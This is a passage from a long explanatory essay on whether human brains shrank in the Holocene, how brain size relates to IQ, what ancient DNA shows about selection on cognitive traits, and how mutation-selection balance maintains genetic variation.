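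### The dispute over whether brains shrank

The most detailed series comes from Europe. Hawks (2011), in *Selection for smaller brains in Holocene human evolution*, gives Henneberg's averages for men:

| Period | Average volume |
|---|---|
| Mesolithic (last foragers) | 1,567 ml |
| Neolithic and Copper Age (first farmers) | 1,496 ml |
| Bronze and Iron Ages | 1,468 ml |
| Roman period | 1,452 ml |
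| Early Middle Ages | 1,449 ml |
| Late Middle Ages | 1,418 ml |
| Modern times | 1,391 ml |

The Mesolithic average comes from only 35 skulls, but the Neolithic one comes from about 1,000. Women's brains also shrank, from 1,373 ml in the Neolithic to 1,210 ml in modern times. Hawks reports falls of 100–150 ml in southern Africa, China and Australia too, although the oldest southern African sample has only 12 skulls. In Nubia, on the Nile, skulls from 3,400 to 600 years ago show no clear trend.

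Most of the European volumes are estimates made by measuring the outside of the skull and subtracting an average bone thickness. On Henneberg's figures, each extra millimetre of internal diameter adds about 31 ml. Because there is bone on both sides of the skull, an error of 1 mm in thickness changes the volume by about 60 ml. Skull bones became thinner in some populations over this period, so assuming the wrong thickness could create or hide a good part of the trend.

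DeSilva, Traniello and colleagues (2021), in *When and Why Did Human Brains Decrease in Size?*, tried to date the fall. They collected the volumes of 985 skulls, from apes that lived nearly 10 million years ago to recent people, and used change-point analysis, which fits a line made of straight pieces to the data to find the dates when the slope changes. They found that brain growth sped up 2.1 million years ago and slowed 1.5 million years ago, and that brains began to shrink only 3,000 years ago, give or take 1,000. The slope of the last piece implies a loss of about 11% since then, about 50 times as fast as the earlier growth.

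In *Did the transition to complex societies in the Holocene drive a reduction in brain size?*, Villmoare and Grabowski (2022) argued that the sample was unsuitable for the question. Only 23 of the skulls came from between 5,000 and 1,000 years ago. More than half, 578, were about 100 years old and came from two sources, and 165 of those belonged to Australian hunter-gatherers. Average skull size differs between regions, partly because body size does, so a change in where the skulls come from can look like a change in skull size over time.

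Villmoare and Grabowski added a significance test that the original study had not reported, and it showed no reliable change 3,000 years ago. They then took only the *Homo sapiens* skulls, used the average for each 100-year period as one data point, and found no change point or decline. They concluded that brain size had been stable for 300,000 years.

This averaging throws away a lot of information. The average for a period with 578 skulls is accurate to about 6 ml, while the figure for a period with a single skull could easily be off by 150 ml, yet both count equally. DeSilva, Fannin and colleagues make the same objection in *Human brains have shrunk* (2023). Villmoare and Grabowski also report the same margin of error and p-value for the trend over 300,000 years as for the one over 30,000 years. Two such different datasets are very unlikely to give identical values, so one of the results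 is probably a copying mistake.

In their reply, DeSilva and colleagues replaced some of the disputed skulls and compared simple averages. *Homo sapiens* skulls from before the end of the ice age average 1,458 ml, and the recent skulls in their data average 1,304 ml. A larger modern sample of 5,288 skulls from 122 populations averages 1,349 ml, which reduces the gap to 109 ml. With 136 ice age skulls, chance is very unlikely to explain a gap of that size. DeSilva and colleagues concede that the shortage of skulls from the key period may make the fall look more recent than it was.

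An uneven mix of male and female skulls could also distort the comparison. According to Saniotis and colleagues, men's brains are on average about 150 ml larger than women's. De Caro (2024), in a commentary also titled *Human brains have shrunk*, noticed that 25 skulls from Afalou in Algeria, about 11,500 years old, probably include 20 men. Without them, the average for 11,700 to 5,000 years ago drops from 1,481 to 1,446 ml. But this cannot account for the whole fall, because even if every ancient skull were male and the modern ones were evenly split, the imbalance would create a difference of only about 75 ml.

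De Caro still found a decline, and suggested that it may have begun with the first *Homo sapiens*. His equation for average volume in millilitres is roughly

V = 1,241 + 50 × log₁₀(age in years)

By this equation, brains lost 50 ml between 100,000 and 10,000 years ago, another 50 ml by 1,000 years ago, and another 50 ml by 100 years ago. The decline is steady on a logarithmic time scale, so in ordinary time it speeds up sharply towards the present. The evidence for the early part of the decline is weak. Skulls more than 23,400 years old average 1,477 ml and those from the rest of the ice age average 1,444 ml, but with 60 to 75 skulls in each group, a gap of 33 ml could easily be due to chance.

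The fall in brain size is therefore much better established than its date. The best evidence for the fall comes from series within a single region, because they don't compare ancient people from one region with modern people from another. Henneberg thought that most of the fall came in the last 3,000 years, which agrees with the change-point analysis, but his European averages suggest a long decline with no sudden start.

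### What could have made brains smaller

The simplest explanation is that brains shrank because bodies did. Stringer's *Why Have Our Brains Started to Shrink?* attributes some of the change to this, and Ruff and colleagues reported in 1997 that human bodies began to shrink about 50,000 years ago. Hawks tested whether bodies shrank enough to explain the change. Among living people, body weight and brain size correlate at about 0.29, from which he calculated that a loss of 1 kg should reduce brain size by 4.3 ml. People lost less than 5 kg in the last 10,000 years, so their brains should have shrunk by about 22 ml at most. A fall of 150 ml would require a loss of almost 35 kg.

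This explanation also predicts that brains should have grown again when bodies did. *Early Life Conditions and Physiological Stress following the Transition to Farming* reports that people in central and southeast Europe became shorter and lighter when they took up farming, then slowly grew larger over the next 6,000 years, most clearly among women. Yet Henneberg's figures for European women show a loss of 163 ml over roughly the same period.

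Populations in warmer places tend to have smaller brains, so Beals, Smith and Dodd suggested in 1984 that the warmer climate after the ice age favoured smaller brains. If so, most of the shrinkage should have come soon after the ice age ended, among foragers as well as farmers. Brains did shrink in Australia, where people remained foragers. But warming doesn't easily explain a decline that continued through the Middle Ages. Hawks also points out that it isn't obvious why warmth should favour a smaller brain, except through its effect on body size.

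Poor food is another possible cause. Early farmers ate less protein and depended on unreliable harvests, so a brain that needed less energy might have been an advantage. If so, brains should have shrunk most among farmers, but the Australian skulls are evidence against food being the only cause.

Dogs, cattle, sheep and pigs have smaller brains than their wild relatives. According to the self-domestication theory, something similar happened to humans because groups prevented their most violent members from having children, and brains shrank as people became calmer. If so, brains should have begun to shrink when this selection began. Supporters of the theory date the start of the selection to 300,000 or 80,000 years ago, which is much too early to explain a fall in brain size in the last 10,000 years.

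The comparison with domestic animals is also weaker than it once seemed. Cucchi, Neaux and colleagues (2024), in *How domestication, feralization and experience-dependent plasticity affect brain size variation*, measured 92 skulls of pigs and wild boars. Domestic pigs' brains were 18% smaller than those of wild boars, while older studies had reported a gap of 30–40%. Even the 18% gap was not statistically significant when they compared individual breeds with wild boars. They found no difference in brain size between adult males and females, which they take as evidence against the idea that selection for less aggressive males shrank the brain.

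DeSilva and colleagues prefer an explanation based on shared knowledge. People in large societies can rely on specialists, on group decisions and, for the last 5,000 years, on writing. If each person had less to work out alone, a smaller brain could save energy with little disadvantage. The world's population grew from about 5 million to more than 100 million between 10,000 and 3,000 years ago. If they are right, brains should have shrunk first, and most, in large and densely settled societies.

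Hunter-gatherers' brains shrank too, which is a problem for this explanation. DeSilva and colleagues point out that foragers also have complex social networks, but ice age foragers presumably had them as well. They compare humans with ants, which also live in large societies and divide their work. Larger colonies go with smaller brains among some fungus-growing ants but with larger brains in other comparisons, so the evidence from ants is mixed.

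In *Shrunken Social Brains?*, Reséndiz-Benhumea, Sangati and colleagues (2021) used a simulation to test whether social interaction can make up for a smaller brain. They gave simulated agents two or three artificial neurons and, over 2,000 generations, selected those with the most varied neural activity. Pairs of two-neuron agents that could sense each other ended up with activity about as varied as that of three-neuron agents on their own. This shows how interaction could make a small network's activity more complex. But the agents had no task to perform, so the result is weak evidence about ability, and ten runs of each kind are too few to establish that the activity was equally varied.

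These explanations have different implications for intelligence. If brains shrank because bodies did, intelligence could have stayed the same. If they shrank because children were badly fed, intelligence may have fallen more than the change in size suggests. Shared knowledge could have allowed individuals to become less intelligent, or helped smaller brains do the same work.

### Larger brains in the twentieth century

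Brain size has recently increased in at least one American town. *Trends in Intracranial and Cerebral Volumes of Framingham Heart Study Participants* (DeCarli, Maillard and colleagues, 2024) compared brain scans of 3,226 people from a long-running health study in Framingham, Massachusetts. The space inside the skull averaged 1,234 ml for people born in the 1930s and 1,321 ml for those born in the 1970s, a rise of 87 ml, or 7%. People also became taller, but the rise was still 77 ml after adjusting for height. These volumes exclude the part of the skull that holds the cerebellum, so they are not comparable with those of fossils.

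The people born in the 1930s were about 24 years older when scanned than those born in the 1970s. This affects the skull measurements less than the brain measurements, because the brain loses tissue with age. When the researchers compared only people aged 55 to 65, those born in the 1950s still had 21 ml more space inside the skull than those born in the 1940s. Some parts of the brain grew more than others, and the volume of grey matter in the cortex rose by only 2%, which could be chance.

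Genetic change cannot explain a rise of about 0.7 SD in 40 years, or one and a half generations. With a heritability of 0.5, the parents' brain sizes would have had to average more than 0.9 SD above their generation's mean, as they would if only the two-fifths of people with the largest brains had children. Better food and health in early life are much more likely causes.

This growth suggests that living conditions could also have caused the earlier fall. Hawks doubted this because the brain reaches 90% of its adult size very early in life and most of the variation in its size is genetic. But if better conditions can add 87 ml in 40 years, worse conditions could have removed a similar amount over thousands of years without any genetic change. People may also have regained some of the loss already. Most of the recent skulls in the 2021 sample are about 100 years old, so they belonged to people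 who grew up before much of this growth.

### Brain size and test scores

Among living people, those with larger brains score slightly higher on intelligence tests. An early brain-scan study reported a correlation of 0.51, but most later studies found a much weaker link. Pietschnig, Gerdesmann and colleagues (2022), in *Of differing methods, disputed estimates and discordant interpretations*, combined 86 studies of more than 26,000 people and got a correlation of 0.24. When they repeated the calculation with many other reasonable choices of studies and methods, the results ranged from 0.10 to 0.37. They think 0.24 is probably somewhat too high because researchers are more likely to report strong results.

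Large single studies avoid the problem of combining different tests and scanners. *Structural brain imaging correlates of general intelligence in UK Biobank* used four cognitive tests and scans from thousands of middle-aged and older British volunteers, and found a correlation of about 0.28 between brain size and intelligence. Brain size therefore accounts for roughly 6–8% of the variation in intelligence.

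Part of the correlation may come from upbringing, since children who grow up in better conditions may have both larger brains and more schooling. Comparing siblings reduces this problem because they share a home. *The causal influence of brain size on human intelligence* (Lee, McGue and colleagues, 2019) found a correlation of about 0.18 between siblings' differences in brain volume and their differences in intelligence. The link therefore persists within families, though it is weaker than between people in general.

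Genetic studies also suggest that upbringing doesn't fully explain the link. *Mendelian randomization suggests that head circumference, but not birth weight and length* reports that genetic variants associated with a larger head in infancy are also associated with higher intelligence scores. Jansen, Nagel and colleagues (2020), in *Genome-wide meta-analysis of brain volume identifies genomic loci and genes*, estimate a genetic correlation of 0.24 between brain volume and intelligence, so variants associated with larger brains weakly tend to go with higher scores.

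### What a fall of one SD would mean

If the correlation among living people also held across time, the expected change in IQ would be

change in IQ = r × change in brain size in SD × 15

where r is the correlation. For a fall of one SD, this gives:

| Correlation | Source | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Lowest estimate from the combined studies | 1.5 points |
| 0.18 | Siblings | 2.7 points |
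| 0.24 | Main estimate from the combined studies | 3.6 points |
| 0.28 | UK Biobank | 4.2 points |
| 0.37 | Highest estimate from the combined studies | 5.6 points |

So even if the whole fall affected ability in this way, it would have lowered average IQ by only a few points.

The same calculation fails when applied to living men and women. Men's brains are about one SD larger than women's, so the calculation implies that men should score about 3.6 points higher, but Saniotis and colleagues report no corresponding difference in test scores. This comparison is an imperfect check, because the designers of some tests choose questions on which men and women do equally well. But it suggests that a link between brain size and test scores within a group may not hold for the averages of two groups.

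The inference is even less reliable across thousands of years, because it depends on why brains shrank. If selection acted directly on brain size, the genetic correlation would be the right one to use, and the loss would be about 3.6 points, assuming size and intelligence are equally heritable. If selection acted on body size or temperament instead, the effect on intelligence could be larger, smaller or zero.

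Other changes in the brain could also have made up for the loss. A fall of 3.6 IQ points over the 400 generations since farming began is 0.0006 SD per generation. With a heritability of 0.5, selection could have offset it if parents had averaged 0.02 IQ points above their generation's mean. Tattersall and colleagues argue that the modern human way of thinking, which they link to the invention of language, departed from the long trend towards larger brains rather than resulting from it. If so, brain size would be a poor guide to the abilities that matter most for civilization.

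### What skulls can reveal about rising intelligence

If selection had raised average intelligence by one SD, or 15 IQ points, since the coldest part of the ice age, brains would have grown by about 0.24 SD, or 35 ml. This assumes that brain size and intelligence have a genetic correlation of 0.24 and equal heritabilities. There are too few ice age skulls to detect a change that small. Living conditions in Framingham changed skull size by more than twice as much in 40 years. Intelligence could therefore have risen by 15 points while worse food or smaller bodies made the average brain shrink.

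Researchers cannot tell from skulls whether intelligence was still rising when people began to farm. The shrinkage in brain size is evidence against selection still enlarging the brain, and researchers have not detected selection on genetic variants associated with brain volume in ancient DNA either. Variants associated with test scores are a more direct way to look for changes in intelligence.

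## What ancient and modern DNA show about selection on cognitive ability

In Europe and the Near East, genetic variants associated with higher scores on intelligence tests became more common over the last 10,000 years, mostly before about 2,000 years ago. The evidence comes from ancient DNA, which shows how common a variant was at different dates. In *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia* (*Nature*, April 2026), Akbari, Perry and colleagues analysed DNA from 15,836 people who lived in this region during the last 18,000 years and from 6,438 living people.

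### Telling selection apart from migration

A variant can become more common without selection. Farmers from southwest Asia moved into Europe and mixed with the foragers there, and herders from the steppe followed in the Bronze Age. If the farmers carried a variant more often than the foragers did, it became more common in Europe even if it gave no advantage.

For each of 9.7 million variants, Akbari and colleagues therefore fitted this equation:

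ln(p / (1 − p)) = α + s × t + g

Here p is how common the variant was in the population a person belonged to, and t is when the person lived, in units of two generations (58 years). The constant α sets the general level, g is the part predicted from the person's genetic relatedness to everyone else in the sample, and s is the strength of selection. s is zero if migration, mixing and chance explain all the changes, and positive if the variant also tended to become more common over time within many different populations. Among the variants that passed the test, the median strength was 0.86%, which would take a variant from 10% of chromosomes to 33% in 10,000 years.

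The equation flags too many variants because real data break some of its statistical assumptions. To find a safe cut-off, the team used genome-wide association studies (GWAS) of living people. Variants under selection must affect the body somehow, so they should be associated with traits more often than random variants are. The rate of association rose with the strength of the evidence for selection, then levelled off at about five times the rate for random variants. The team took this as a sign that few false positives remained, and set the cut-off at 8.23 standard errors from zero instead of the usual 5.45.

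The cut-off was passed by 479 places in the genome, each with a probability of more than 99% that selection had acted there. Earlier studies had reported 38 selected places outside one complicated region of immune genes, and only 18 of them passed. Directional selection accounted for only about 2% of all changes in variant frequency.

The 479 places matter most for blood and immunity, and no more than average for psychiatric and neurological traits. This doesn't rule out selection on intelligence, which the test could hardly have detected in any single variant. Suppose people who are one SD more intelligent leave 1% more children. A variant that adds 0.02 SD then has an advantage of 0.02%, but the typical error in s is 0.17%. To detect such selection, researchers have to look at thousands of variants together.

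### The rise in the score for intelligence tests

Akbari and colleagues used three tests to look for selection on many variants at once:

1. They measured how the usual polygenic score, weighted by estimated effects, changed over time after allowing for relatedness.
2. They repeated this using only the direction of each variant's effect, because estimates of its size are less reliable.
3. They compared variants across the whole genome to see whether those that raise a trait also tended to have a positive s.

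They applied these tests to 563 GWAS, and 44 passed all three. The table gives some of the results. The first two columns of numbers show the change over 10,000 years, in SDs of the score among living people.

| Score | Weighted by effect | Direction only | Correlation with s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household income | +1.12 | +1.20 | +0.22 |
| Intelligence tests | +0.74 | +0.70 | +0.13 |
| Years of schooling | +0.63 | +0.57 | +0.15 |
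| Bipolar disorder | −0.63 | −0.61 | −0.15 |
| Schizophrenia | −0.74 | −0.79 | −0.18 |
| Body fat | −1.04 | −0.97 | −0.14 |

The estimate of 0.74 has a standard error of 0.12, so the data are compatible with a rise of about 0.5 to 1 SD. When the team repeated the analysis in 2,000-year windows, they found that most of the rise came before 2,000 years ago and that the trend since then was close to zero. The rise was spread over many places in the genome. For intelligence, income and schooling, the team had to leave out between 449 and 1,056 of them before the trend stopped being significant.

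The score for brain volume showed no significant change, but the test would probably have missed the small rise expected if selection had raised the schooling score and brain volume had merely followed. The two traits have a genetic correlation of 0.26, so a 0.63 SD rise in the schooling score would have come with a rise of roughly 0.16 SD in the brain volume score, and the standard error was about 0.13.

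### Could ancestry explain the result?

In a GWAS, differences in ancestry can look like effects of genes, a problem geneticists call population stratification. Suppose northern Europeans are taller than southern Europeans only because of their living conditions. Any variant more common in the north will then seem to increase height, and a score made from such variants will partly measure northern ancestry. In ancient DNA, that score would rise whenever people with more northern ancestry moved in.

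Population stratification has misled researchers before. *How population stratification led to a decade of sensationally false genetic findings* describes how they came to believe that selection had rapidly changed height in Europe. In 2019, two studies showed that stratification explained all or nearly all of the evidence for this change.

Height is therefore a good test of the new method. Akbari and colleagues found a highly significant trend in the height score (P = 7 × 10⁻¹⁵⁹), but it was no longer significant when they corrected for relatedness (P = 0.21).

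But scores for intelligence are more vulnerable to confounding than scores for height. Family-based GWAS compare people with their own parents or siblings, which removes most of the influence of ancestry and upbringing. Tan and colleagues (2024) compared family-based GWAS with standard GWAS, and their results suggest that confounding accounts for about 10% of the estimated effects on height and more than 60% of those on cognitive performance. Smith and colleagues (2025) found that part of the confounding in a large study of schooling follows the difference in ancestry between northern and southern Europe. They also found traces of such confounding in ancient DNA.

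Akbari and colleagues ran two further checks, mainly on schooling, because it has the largest GWAS. In one, they replaced European estimates of each variant's effect with East Asian ones. The pattern of ancestry within East Asia is unrelated to migrations in ancient Europe, so it could not create a false trend there. The schooling score still rose significantly on all three tests, with P-values between 7 × 10⁻⁵ and 4 × 10⁻¹². This is the best evidence that migration alone does not explain the trend. It does not rule out confounding by upbringing, because parents may influence their children's schooling in similar ways in both regions.

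The other check used family-based estimates, which remove both problems but come from far fewer people. The schooling score again rose on all three tests, but only with P-values of 0.016 to 0.029. The three tests usually give similar results, so passing all three is little more evidence than passing one. Schooling was also the only one of 34 traits to pass all three, and chance could easily produce one such result among 34. Tan and colleagues had included cognitive performance among their traits, and it did not pass. With so little data, that isn't evidence against selection, but the family-based support is for schooling rather than intelligence.

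John Hawks raises a different problem in *How human evolution has been speeding up*. Most variants in a polygenic score don't affect the trait themselves, but people tend to inherit them with a nearby variant that does. These associations differ between populations and change over time, so a score may become less accurate as researchers apply it to older DNA. That would usually make a real trend harder to detect rather than create a false one, but it makes the size of the trend uncertain.

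Selection probably made variants associated with schooling more common in West Eurasia. It probably did the same for variants associated with test scores, since the two sets overlap heavily, but nobody has confirmed this separately with family data.

### The claim that average IQ rose from 70 to 100

In the 2025 debate about gene editing, a supporter claimed that average IQ in Europe, as measured in a modern environment, had risen from about 70 to about 100 over the last 9,000 years. The supporter's evidence was a graph of the polygenic score for intelligence from an earlier version of the same research.

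The graph in the published study has two lines, one for the average score of the people who lived at each date and one for the trend that remains after correcting for relatedness. The average includes the effects of migration, so it could rise because farmers with higher scores replaced foragers with lower ones, even if nobody's score affected how many children they had. It also depends on comparing the scores of peoples with different ancestry, which gave badly wrong results for height.

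A rise of 30 IQ points is 2 SD, so the claim must rest on the average. The corrected trend is 0.67 SD over 9,000 years, which would be only 10 IQ points even if each SD of the score were worth 15.

But one SD of the score corresponds to much less than 15 IQ points, because the score explains only a small part of the differences in IQ between people. If it explains 10% of the variance, a 2 SD rise in the score predicts a rise of about 9.5 IQ points. So even if we accept the uncorrected average, the claim is about three times too high.

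### Converting the score into IQ points

The corrected trend can be converted in two ways, which give very different answers. One counts only the variants in the score:

change in IQ = change in score × √R² × 15

R² is the share of the variance in intelligence that the score explains. With a change of 0.74 SD and an R² of 10%, the result is 0.74 × 0.316 × 15, or about 3.5 points.

This estimate assumes that each variant had the same effect in the past as it has now, and that the score predicts intelligence because the variants affect the intelligence of the people who carry them. If half of the score's predictive power came from ancestry or upbringing, the gain would be about 1.8 points. An R² of 10% is also near the top of the published range. At 5%, the gain would be 2.5 points.

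However, if selection favoured intelligence itself, it would also have changed all the relevant variants that the score misses. With a heritability (h²) of 50%, genes explain five times as much of the variance as the score does. If every variant responded in proportion to its effect, then

change in IQ = 3.5 × h² / R² = 3.5 × 0.5 / 0.1

or about 17.5 points.

This estimate needs stronger assumptions. Selection must have acted on intelligence itself, not on another trait that shares some of its genetic variants. Heritability must also have been about 50% among ancient farmers. The variants outside the score must have behaved like those in it, although many of them are rare and harmful, and new mutations keep replacing the ones that selection removes. The estimate also gets larger as the score gets less accurate. It would be 25 points with an R² of 5%, because the score would have to represent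 a larger unmeasured part of the genome.

The 3.5 points are therefore a reasonable estimate of what the known variants contributed, if their effects are real. The 17.5 points are closer to an upper limit than a best guess. Both figures describe how people with those genes would score in a modern environment, not how the first farmers would have scored in theirs.

### What selection may have favoured

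Akbari and colleagues warn against treating the trend as proof that selection favoured intelligence. Most of the societies they studied had no intelligence tests, household incomes or schooling, so selection must have acted on something else that the same variants influence.

Health is one trait that selection may have favoured. The variants that raise the scores for intelligence, income and schooling overlap strongly with those that lower risk factors for type 2 diabetes, and selection acted against body fat and a wide waist over the same period. If selection favoured a leaner body, the intelligence score could have risen as a side effect. The score for walking pace also rose, by 0.87 SD, and the score for a decline in overall health fell by 0.83 SD.

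The income score rose more than the intelligence score, which also suggests that selection favoured something broader than the ability to solve test problems. The team tried to identify what that was by dividing schooling into a cognitive part and a non-cognitive part, which includes traits such as persistence. The scores for both parts rose, and the difference between them was not significant.

Hawks thinks people's choices mattered most. In his view, the people who left the most descendants were those who stayed in large, growing societies despite their poor food, disease and bad rulers. Any variants that were slightly more common among such people would have spread too. This is plausible but very hard to test, because a willingness to live in a crowded village leaves no trace in a skeleton.

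If the trend was a side effect of selection on another trait, the estimate of 17.5 points no longer holds, because selection would have changed only the variants that affect both traits. The estimate of 3.5 points could still be right, because genes that make people more intelligent do so regardless of why selection favoured them.

As the score for intelligence rose over thousands of years, the scores for schizophrenia and bipolar disorder fell, by 0.74 SD and 0.63 SD. If mental illness were the main drawback of greater intelligence, those scores should have risen too. A trade-off is still possible, because selection could have acted on each trait separately, but it was evidently too weak to stop the scores from moving in opposite directions.

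### Other regions and living populations

Most ancient DNA comes from Europe, partly because DNA survives better in cold places. In *Convergent natural selection at both ends of Eurasia*, Barton, Rohland and colleagues from the same team applied the same method to 1,862 ancient people from East Eurasia. They found 40 places in the genome where selection had acted, which mainly affect immunity and metabolism. Selection had acted similarly at both ends of the continent, on single variants and on complex traits. People in the two regions took up farming separately, so a similar way of life probably favoured similar variants. It would be surprising if the variants associated with schooling were a complete exception, but the evidence about them is indirect.

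In *Global patterns of natural selection inferred using ancient DNA* (2026), Colbran, Terhorst and Mathieson independently studied 7,244 people from five regions using a different method. They found 24 places in the genome under selection in Europe, four in East Asia, three in the Americas, and none in Africa or South Asia. These numbers mostly reflect how much data each region has. Even in Europe, the method would detect a variant with a 2% selective advantage only about half the time.

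Colbran and colleagues avoided stratification by using European GWAS to look for selection only outside Europe. None of the 33 traits they tested this way was cognitive. Their method can also detect an equilibrium. If stabilizing selection holds a trait in place, the frequencies of the variants that affect it should stay closer to what ancestry predicts than they would by chance. They found this pattern for women's waist-to-hip ratio both in and outside Europe. The same test on intelligence could show whether it was at an equilibrium outside Europe.

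None of this work can rank living populations by intelligence, although some writers have used it that way. Nine days after the first version of the West Eurasian study appeared, Emil Kirkegaard wrote in the magazine *Aporia* that ancient foragers had apparently been much duller than farmers. *Race Realism vs. 15,836 Ancient Genomes* quotes the remark and argues that the controls geneticists now use count against such conclusions. The corrected trend comes from comparing people of similar ancestry who lived at different times, not from comparing living populations.

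Comparing their polygenic scores directly does not work either, because the averages depend too much on the method. *How population stratification led to a decade of sensationally false genetic findings* shows this with scores for cognitive performance in five broad groups of living people. The European group had the highest average when the scores used effects from an ordinary GWAS, but with effects from a family-based GWAS, the African group had the highest, nearly one SD above the world average. Changing one technical setting in the ordinary version moved the African group from the middle to last place.

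### Selection in the last hundred years

In Iceland, selection over the past century has lowered the average polygenic score for schooling, the reverse of the ancient trend. Researchers have reported selection in the same direction in Britain and the United States, where people with higher scores tend to have slightly fewer children.

Even a small effect could matter if it lasted. If the average score fell by 0.01 SD per generation, it would take 74 generations, or about 2,100 years, to fall by 0.74 SD. At 0.05 SD per generation, it would take 15 generations, or a little over 400 years. Over a few decades, though, genetic change this slow would be hard to notice. Jonathan Beauchamp, who published one of these studies in 2016, pointed out that culture, policy and the economy had much larger effects on schooling, which increased enormously even while selection slowly favoured less of it.

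Stratification could explain this finding too. If people in poorer areas have more children and less schooling, a score that partly measures where their ancestors lived will seem to be under selection. Using family-based data, which avoid much of this problem, Tan and colleagues found no significant genetic correlation between schooling and number of children. They found a positive correlation for cognitive performance, so the variants that raise test scores tended to go with more children.

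That result is uncertain because the family samples are small, but it is evidence against Friedman's suggestion that intelligence itself leads people to have fewer children. Nobody knows yet whether selection is raising or lowering intelligence in rich countries.

### Do genes really change slowly?

For many traits, the new results from the West Eurasian study make it hard to believe that humans reached an evolutionary optimum a few hundred thousand years ago. Researchers had tended to assume this, according to David Reich, who leads the team behind the study (quoted in *Humans Haven't Stopped Evolving*, Brouillette 2026). The results also test a premise of the minimum-intelligence argument, that genetic change raises average intelligence slowly.

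At 29 years a generation, 10,000 years is about 345 generations. A gain of 3.5 IQ points over that time is 0.0007 SD per generation, and a gain of 17.5 points is 0.0034 SD. Both rates are fast compared with the long-run growth of brain size, which was about 0.0001 SD per generation.

If the gain was 3.5 points, it barely weakens the argument. Inherited ability in West Eurasia would have risen by about a quarter of an SD between the start of farming and industrialization. If people there had only just become able to farm 10,000 years ago, they would still be close to that threshold today.

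A gain of 17.5 points would put people today more than one SD above the level at which their ancestors began to farm, so they would no longer be barely intelligent enough for farming. If the average had been 17.5 points lower when farming began, with the same spread, only 1 person in 65,000 would have had the inherited ability to reach an IQ of 145 in modern conditions, compared with 1 in 740 at today's average. Industry might then have depended on genetic change that came after farming, with inherited ability and technology increasing together.

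Neither rate can have lasted long, since even the slower one would have added 7 SD over the 300,000 years since the first *Homo sapiens*. Akbari and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from individual variants. If selection had been this widespread and constant for tens of thousands of years, many variants would be universal in one population and absent from another, but geneticists know of only a handful. So the strength or direction of selection must have kept changing, or selection must have become much stronger after people began to farm.

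Hawks and his colleagues reported in 2007 that human adaptive evolution had accelerated. He attributes this to new environments and to larger populations, which produce more new mutations. For intelligence, the new environments probably mattered more, since selection can act on existing common variants without new mutations.

A rise that began with farming would fit the view that intelligence was at an equilibrium among foragers until farming shifted it. Theoretical work cited by Akbari and colleagues suggests that a trait can move to a new optimum in about 100 generations, or 2,900 years. The trend for intelligence lasted longer, so the optimum may have kept moving. The flat trend of the last 2,000 years could mean that people had reached a new equilibrium, or that selection in different directions cancelled out.

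The study therefore gives good reason to doubt that intelligence was at an equilibrium in West Eurasia during the first several thousand years of farming. A trend measured over the last 10,000 years cannot show whether intelligence was already rising among the foragers of the ice age, before farming began. Akbari and colleagues say that DNA from people who lived more than 8,000 years ago would do most to increase the power of their method.

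## Mutation load and why genetic differences in intelligence persist

Selection tends to use up the genetic variation it works on. If more intelligent people always left more children, the variants that raise intelligence should eventually have spread to everyone. Yet about half of the variation in test scores is still associated with genetic differences. These differences may remain because selection was still at work when people began to farm, but they can also persist indefinitely in a population whose average intelligence has stopped changing, because mutation keeps producing new ones.

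### How common a harmful mutation becomes

Suppose a gene suffers a harmful mutation once for every 100,000 copies that parents pass on, and a person with one damaged copy has 1% fewer children. Call the mutation rate u, the strength of selection s, and the share of copies that are damaged p. Each generation, mutation adds about u to this share and selection removes about s × p. The share stops changing when the two are equal:

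p = u / s

Here p is 0.00001 / 0.01, so one copy in 1,000 is damaged. Everyone has two copies, so about one person in 500 carries a damaged one. Lynch uses the same formula in *Mutation and Human Exceptionalism* and notes that selection of this strength takes about 100 generations to remove a mutation. If selection were ten times weaker, damaged copies would be ten times as common.

The geneticist Hermann Muller compared mutation load to a delivery company's fleet, in an example that Maxwell retells in *Fitness, Mutational Load, and Eugenics*. A company that buys two trucks a year and keeps each for three years always has six. The number of harmful mutations a person carries likewise depends on how many arise in each generation and how many generations they last.

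The total loss of fitness depends mainly on how many harmful mutations arise. A share 2p of people carry a damaged copy and each loses s in fitness. Since p = u / s, the average loss is 2 × (u / s) × s, or 2u. The strength of selection, s, cancels out because a milder mutation does less harm to each carrier but lasts longer and reaches more people.

The average loss of intelligence, however, does depend on the strength of selection. If each damaged copy lowers ability by a, the average loss is 2au / s, which grows as selection weakens. With 5,000 such genes, where each damaged copy lowers ability by 0.1 SD, the average person would be 1 SD below someone with no damaged copies. If selection were half as strong, the gap would be 2 SD. Mutation and selection can therefore be in balance in a population that still carries a large mutation load in intelligence.

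### Four explanations

Mutation-selection balance is one of four common explanations for why people still differ. Each predicts a different pattern among the variants that affect intelligence.

| Explanation | Frequency and size of effect | Direction of effect |
|---|---|---|
| Mutation-selection balance | Mostly rare, and rarer the more harm they do | The rare version nearly always lowers ability |
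| Stabilizing selection | Small effects can be common, large ones are rare | The rare version raises ability about as often as it lowers it |
| Trade-offs or changing environments | Even fairly large effects can be common | Versions that raise ability do harm in other ways or at other times |
| Unfinished directional selection | Any frequency, but changing over time | Versions that raise ability are spreading |

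*Evolutionary and differential psychology* favours mutation-selection balance because greater intelligence, unlike differences in personality, seems to have very few drawbacks. That is a reasonable starting point, though comparisons between people can hide drawbacks.

Stabilizing selection also removes variation, but when thousands of variants affect a trait, it has little effect on most of them. Suppose people 1 SD above or below the best level have 2.5% fewer children. A variant that adds 0.02 SD helps carriers who are below that level and harms those who are above it. These effects nearly cancel, so carriers have only 0.001% fewer children on average (2.5% × 0.02²). In a population of 10,000 adults, selection that weak matters less than chance, so the variant can drift to any frequency. For a variant that adds 0.2 SD, the reduction is 100 times as large, and selection keeps the variant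 rare.

A trade-off preserves variation only if a variant's advantage shifts with conditions or shrinks as the variant becomes common. Otherwise, selection eliminates the variant if its drawback outweighs its benefit, and spreads it to everyone if the benefit is larger.

Genetic differences in intelligence could plausibly persist because directional selection is unfinished, since selection changes the frequency of each variant slowly. Suppose an extra SD of intelligence leads to 1% more children. A variant that adds 0.02 SD would then take about 22,000 generations, or 550,000 years, to go from 10% of the population to 90%. But steady selection at this rate would also have raised average intelligence by 0.005 SD per generation, or 110 SD over the same period, unless new mutations or other losses had offset nearly all of the gain. Unfinished selection can therefore explain current differences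 only if it was recent or intermittent. The trends in ancient DNA from West Eurasia fit this.

### Common variants

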